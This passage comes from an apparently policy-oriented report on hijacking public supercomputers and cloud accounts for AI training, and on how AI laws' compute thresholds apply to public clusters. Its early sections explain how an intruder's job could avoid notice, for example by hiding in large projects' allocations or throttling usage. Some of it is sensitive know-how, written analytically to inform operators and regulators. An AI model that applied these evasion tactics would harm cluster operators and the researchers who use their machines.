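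Users also bring their own software. Coles and colleagues explain that the Swiss centre encourages this because AI tools change so fast. A program the staff have never seen is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Updating these machines is slow as well. Jobs on Bath's cluster could run for a week, so staff had to wait that long to empty the machine without losing anyone's work. They typically updated it once a year. Money is also a problem. RIKEN admits that it spends little on Fugaku's security compared with electricity and other running costs.

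### How much could an intruder steal?

Suppose an intruder uses 64 H100s for 48 hours. At 30% utilisation, the theft yields:

**64 × 172,800 seconds × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP**

This is 3,072 GPU-hours, worth about $8,400 at October's lower rental price. It is more than enough to fine-tune an open-weight model. It would also be enough for about 50 attacks like the one that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, if an open model could carry them out at the same cost. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 300 times as much compute. The table compares thefts of different sizes, using Isambard-AI as the target.

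| Chips and time | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of Isambard-AI | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for 48 hours | 384 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 0.15% | $1,050 |
| 64 for 48 hours | 3,072 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.2% | $8,400 |
| 64 for 22 days | 34,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 1.2% | $93,000 |
| 1,000 for 39 days | 936,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 18% | $2.6 million |

A 48-hour job on 64 chips wouldn't stand out by its size or length. On ARCHER, jobs of around 24 hours used the most computing time, with a second peak at about 48 hours. But a program called a scheduler queues jobs, records who ran each one, and charges the time to a project. Accounts on the largest projects are therefore the most useful to steal, because the job would use a smaller share of the project's time. On the smallest British grant, the job's 3,072 GPU-hours would be almost a third of the total, and the account's owner would probably notice. In a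 project with 1.4 million GPU-hours, they would be 0.2%, and the job could easily pass for a colleague's experiment.

An intruder with full control of the machine could bypass the queue and start programs directly, but those programs would compete with other users' jobs for the same chips. CERT-EU reports that cryptocurrency miners often limit how much of a processor they use to avoid notice. This works for mining because any amount of output earns something, but a training run at a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long, which gives staff more time to find it.

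However, people who notice the effects of an intrusion don't always recognise the cause. In *Malware incident*, an entry in a physics laboratory's log, Pooyan (2024) describes noticing an overloaded computer and first treating it as a memory problem. The cause was cryptocurrency-mining malware, which ran for about two days, as long as the 64-chip theft in the example.

Using 1,000 chips for a month would be harder. Large research machines are usually busy, so hundreds of users would wait longer for their jobs. An intruder also couldn't ask for the special priority and engineering help that the Apertus run needed. They could spread the work over several clusters, as Stakkato's reach suggests, but chips in different cities can't exchange results fast enough for ordinary large-scale training.

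This evidence doesn't rule out that someone has trained a harmful model this way. Intruders often tamper with logs, and operators rarely publish full investigations. Most of the known cases also predate strong open-weight models, so earlier intruders had much less reason to use hijacked chips for AI. The realistic danger is a short fine-tuning job or a batch of hacking agents, and neither needs so much computing power that the theft would be conspicuous.

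### The network can matter more than the chips

While preparing Apertus, people using the Swiss centre's machines downloaded large numbers of small files from websites to check which sites had opted out of AI training. This set off alarms at internet providers because the requests looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. The centre's connection carries 400 gigabits per second, as much as 4,000 household lines at 100 megabits per second, so it can easily strain a provider's network.

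Nobody had broken in or meant any harm, but providers could still have blocked the centre's addresses, which would have cut off unrelated scientists from services they needed. Coles and colleagues say the centre has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

An intruder could do this on purpose with very little chip time. The scheduler would show a small, ordinary job while the damage happened elsewhere. In the Swiss case, the alerts came from outside providers. Hacking agents would cause the same problem, since each one uses few chips but may contact thousands of targets. Operators who watch only for unusually large jobs would miss both kinds of misuse.

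Intruders may also gain more from stealing files than from using the chips. A biological model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can copy that in 11 minutes. If a research team had withheld such a model because it was hazardous, an intruder could copy it in minutes instead of spending millions of dollars on compute to train one. The intruders at Fugaku may have taken research data, although RIKEN has found no specific evidence that research results leaked.

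### Stolen cloud accounts

Criminals have also stolen compute for years by using other people's cloud accounts. In 2020, CERT-EU described TeamTNT, a group whose self-spreading malware stole Amazon cloud credentials and mined cryptocurrency. In 2024, the security company Sysdig found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to run Anthropic's Claude. It estimated that this could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, enough to rent about 700 H100s for a day at October's lower price.

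A cloud account is usually a more convenient target than a public research computer. The thief doesn't have to wait in line behind researchers, can choose their own software, and can switch to another stolen account when the first one stops working. The account's owner may not notice until a spending alert or the monthly bill arrives. Cloud companies limit how many AI chips a customer can start without approval, but that matters little to a thief who needs one server or only wants to run a model the cloud company already hosts.

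A hijacked cluster is better for jobs that need dozens or hundreds of connected chips, which were the hardest kind of compute to rent in 2026. A capable group that lacked money or couldn't pass a provider's checks might find such a cluster useful, though a state has easier options.

Each kind of theft can also lead to the other. Researchers keep cloud keys on research machines, so the intruders at Fugaku may have gained access to commercial computing that they can use long after RIKEN has locked them out. RIKEN has asked the owners to cancel all 430 keys, but each key works until its owner cancels it.

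## When do public clusters reach the scale that AI laws regulate?

Several public supercomputers could already train a model with enough compute to trigger the EU's strictest rules for AI models, if one project had the whole machine for one to ten weeks. No project on a public research machine is known to have done this. American state laws start at ten times as much compute, which would take today's large public machines between three months and two years. All of these laws put the duties on the model's developer, so the centre that owns the computer has none unless it also develops or releases the model.

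### The thresholds

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The table lists the main thresholds, along with one from an American order no longer in force.

| Rule | Compute | Status | Who has the duties | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, as a guideline | Applies since August 2025 | Whoever releases the model under their own name | Exempt for models used only for research |
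| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | The same | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Whoever trains the model | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Enforceable from January 2027 | Whoever trains the model, except governments | Exempt for academic research in New York |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 per model, or 10^20 per second per cluster | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers and cluster owners | Covered if they owned such a cluster |

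Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

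The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but doesn't have to test for dangerous abilities.

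Neither threshold is decisive. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but can't base that argument on the model's safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk.

People who modify someone else's model become providers only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If they can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Reaching the second limit takes about 31,000 H100-hours at 30% utilisation, which an ordinary public grant could cover. But most developers of open-weight models publish enough to estimate the original compute, and the limit is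 then usually much higher. For Kimi K2.5 it would be 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the largest British grant can supply.

The 10^25 threshold may not last. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. By April 2026, tens of models were about to exceed it, but the Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission seems not to have changed the threshold since. According to the National Law Review, this year's amendment to the Act delayed some other rules but left those for general-purpose models on schedule.

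### California, New York and the revoked order

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a general model, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These "frontier developers" must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Only the developer's own compute counts towards the threshold, so someone who lightly fine-tunes a huge open model isn't covered.

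The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds for compute and revenue, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

President Biden's order of October 2023 required anyone who owned a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second to report its location and total computing power to the government. A cluster of that speed would need about 100,000 H100s in one data centre and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 39 days at 30% utilisation. The order also set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and none of the laws now in force has an equivalent of either rule.

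### Universities and public bodies

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and used only for scientific research, or to research on a model before its release. A university could therefore train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, study it and publish a paper without becoming a provider. It would probably become one if it released the model to the public, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and covers models released for free. But the release must be part of a "commercial activity", so a university might argue that a free research model doesn't count.

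*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, Lawfare, 2026) warns that models that were never publicly released may still fall under the Act. The European Commission includes models used for internal processes that affect people's rights, so a ministry that trained a model on a national supercomputer and used it to assess benefit claims could be the model's provider.

When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. If one body pays another to develop a model and then releases the model under its own name, the body that paid is the provider. In either case, the supercomputing centre is the provider only if it coordinated the project or released the model.

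Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties, but lose this exemption if their model poses systemic risk. They also lose it if the licence limits the model to research use. This could discourage a cautious university from restricting its model. However, the Commission allows providers to carry out reasonable user checks and to include licence terms that ban uses posing a significant risk to public safety.

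Academic models also influenced the lower threshold. The Commission first proposed a different threshold in its consultation, based partly on models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It dropped these examples because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that shares a publicly funded AI computing centre. The law doesn't cover government bodies either, because only nongovernmental entities count as developers. A private university in another state is not exempt if people run its model in New York.

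California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out. Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so one that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP might have the law's heavier duties. But SB 53 doesn't define "person", so it is unclear whether the law covers state universities and government laboratories. The law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California.

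### How long each machine would take

The next table shows how long each machine would need if one project used every chip at 30% utilisation. Each chip in the first four rows counts as one H100, or 10^15 FLOP per second. The machines in the other rows have or will probably have newer chips, which count as 2.5 H100s each.

| Machine | Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
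| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,444 | 71 | 709 | Running |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 36 | 359 | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 16 | 161 | Running |
| El Capitan, US Department of Energy | about 44,000 | 9 | 88 | Running |
| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 | 39 | 386 | Open to early users |
| Equinox, US Department of Energy | 10,000 | 15 | 154 | Planned |
| Solstice, US Department of Energy | 100,000 | 1.5 | 15 | Planned |
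| Larger EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 1.5 | 15 | Selecting builders |

Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, is the newest machine on the list. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) gives its AI speed as 20 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That is probably the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. Ordinary training can't use this shortcut, so the table uses half the published speed. If it used the full published speed instead, Horizon would reach 10^25 FLOP in 19 days.

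El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is one of the Department of Energy's largest existing machines. The department built it mainly for nuclear weapons research, so it is hardly available for a months-long language model run. Solstice would be far more powerful and is meant for training AI, but it and Equinox are still being planned.

No EU gigafactory exists yet, and the first will probably start operating in 2028. The four smaller sites, with at least 75,000 chips each, would take about two days to reach 10^25 FLOP and three weeks to reach 10^26.

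These times are optimistic for the largest machines, because utilisation tends to fall as more chips have to exchange results. The Swiss team reached 30% utilisation with up to 4,096 chips, and nobody has shown that JUPITER could match that with 24,000. But many newer models train partly with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so using 8-bit numbers could nearly halve the time needed to reach a threshold.

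### Why one project rarely gets the whole machine

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 9.3 million H100-hours. That is more than Britain's entire 2026 AI Open Access round offered, and over six times its largest grant. At October's lower rental price, the run would cost about $25 million.

Public machines also have many other users. If one model used all of Alps for 36 days, every other Swiss project on the machine would have to stop. Even Apertus used only about a quarter of the chips on average, and it stayed below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

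A team willing to train for a year could reach 10^25 FLOP with a tenth of Alps or less than a twentieth of JUPITER. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the team's methods would be badly out of date by the time the run finished.

Large runs will become common if governments build machines mainly for training AI and reserve them for a few developers. South Korea plans to do this from 2027 with 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. A team that gets all of them could pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in five months, if each chip is at least as fast as those planned for Equinox.

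A project at a gigafactory could pass the EU's threshold without special treatment. Using a thousand chips, or 1% of a larger site, it could do so in about five months. The Commission could then have to supervise many publicly supported models that are far behind the frontier, unless it raises the threshold first.

None of the laws in force requires a cluster's operator to report a training run at the regulated scale, although its staff could see the job and calculate the compute. Regulators mostly depend on developers to report their own runs. A public funder is better placed than a commercial cloud to fill this gap, because applicants already have to state how many GPU-hours they need and what they plan to train.

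### How publicly backed and sovereign models count their compute

The Commission accepts either of two calculations, essentially the chip-based and parameter-based formulas from the first section. The result only needs to be accurate to within 30%.

Italy's EngGPT2 is a good example of the chip-based method. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured utilisation separately for each stage of training:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
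|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Adapting the model to long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Well below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | about 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 |

The other method gives a similar answer. EngGPT2 has about 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the 30% margin. Using all 16 billion parameters by mistake would give 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the lower mark.

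Ciarfaglia and colleagues nevertheless classify EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model under the Act. The Commission's guidelines allow this for a model below 10^23 FLOP if it is unusually versatile. The developers may also have chosen this classification as a precaution, since they advertise the model as fully compliant with EU law.

The definition of training compute matters more for larger models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples the developer discarded. It excludes compute used for public synthetic data, failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any stronger model that served as a teacher for distillation. Motif therefore wouldn't have to count the compute used to generate Nvidia's public Nemotron data towards Motif 3's total. Even if all of Motif's chip time counted, the total would be about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation,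 which is below the systemic-risk threshold.

A provider must also add any further training of the same model to its compute count. The larger version of Apertus 1.5 is at about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on another 7 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25, although it would probably still be far behind the most capable models.

The one-third rule can miss projects like Thomson, a private project by the information company Thomson Reuters, with Imperial College London among its partners. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted a "sovereign" model that an organisation could control itself, but thought training one from scratch was wasteful. So they retrained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B using no more than 368 B200 GPUs, fewer than half as many as each Korean team received. The final run lasted three weeks and cost under $450,000, though the whole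 programme cost about $40 million.

At 30% utilisation, 368 B200s deliver about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP in three weeks. The original model uses 17 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters' final run added about 12%. That would be well below the one-third limit, so Thomson Reuters wouldn't become the provider of a new model.

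Yet Chen and colleagues compare the improvement to several generations of models. On their own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, higher than both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. This doesn't show that the retraining made the model more dangerous, because the tests are weighted towards law and tax and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. But it casts doubt on the Commission's assumption that only a very large modification can change a model significantly. A team could use a large British grant to do the same amount of training, aimed at a more hazardous skill.

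### Do the thresholds track the hazard?

The compute thresholds in AI laws do not closely track dangerous capabilities. Restoring hazardous knowledge that had been filtered out of a small model took about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 and Motif 3 both came close to the open frontier with less compute than that threshold.

The laws leave a larger gap for biological models. Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 22 times the biological threshold in the revoked American order. The EU's compute guideline doesn't apply to it because it generates DNA sequences rather than language or pictures. Someone could train a similar model on a public machine today, include human viruses in the data, and not be required by any of these thresholds to tell a regulator.

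The thresholds also become less informative as training methods improve. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen by a factor of three each year, an expert team could now match a model from just above that threshold with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it has fallen by a factor of ten each year, the team would need only 10^22 FLOP, roughly what the smallest British grant supplies.

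This is a reason to lower the threshold, but France and Germany wanted to raise it. Both positions make sense because they assume different purposes. If the purpose is to supervise the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models advance. The Commission interprets systemic risk this way, tying it to the best models of the day instead of a fixed level of ability. If the purpose is to control a particular danger, such as help with making a virus, the threshold would have to fall every year, until it covered many harmless academic projects.

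Compute is a practical first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. New dangers also usually appear first at the frontier. California's legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

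For now, nearly all models trained on public research clusters fall below the thresholds at which AI laws require risk assessments, so developers and their funders decide whether to test them for hazards.
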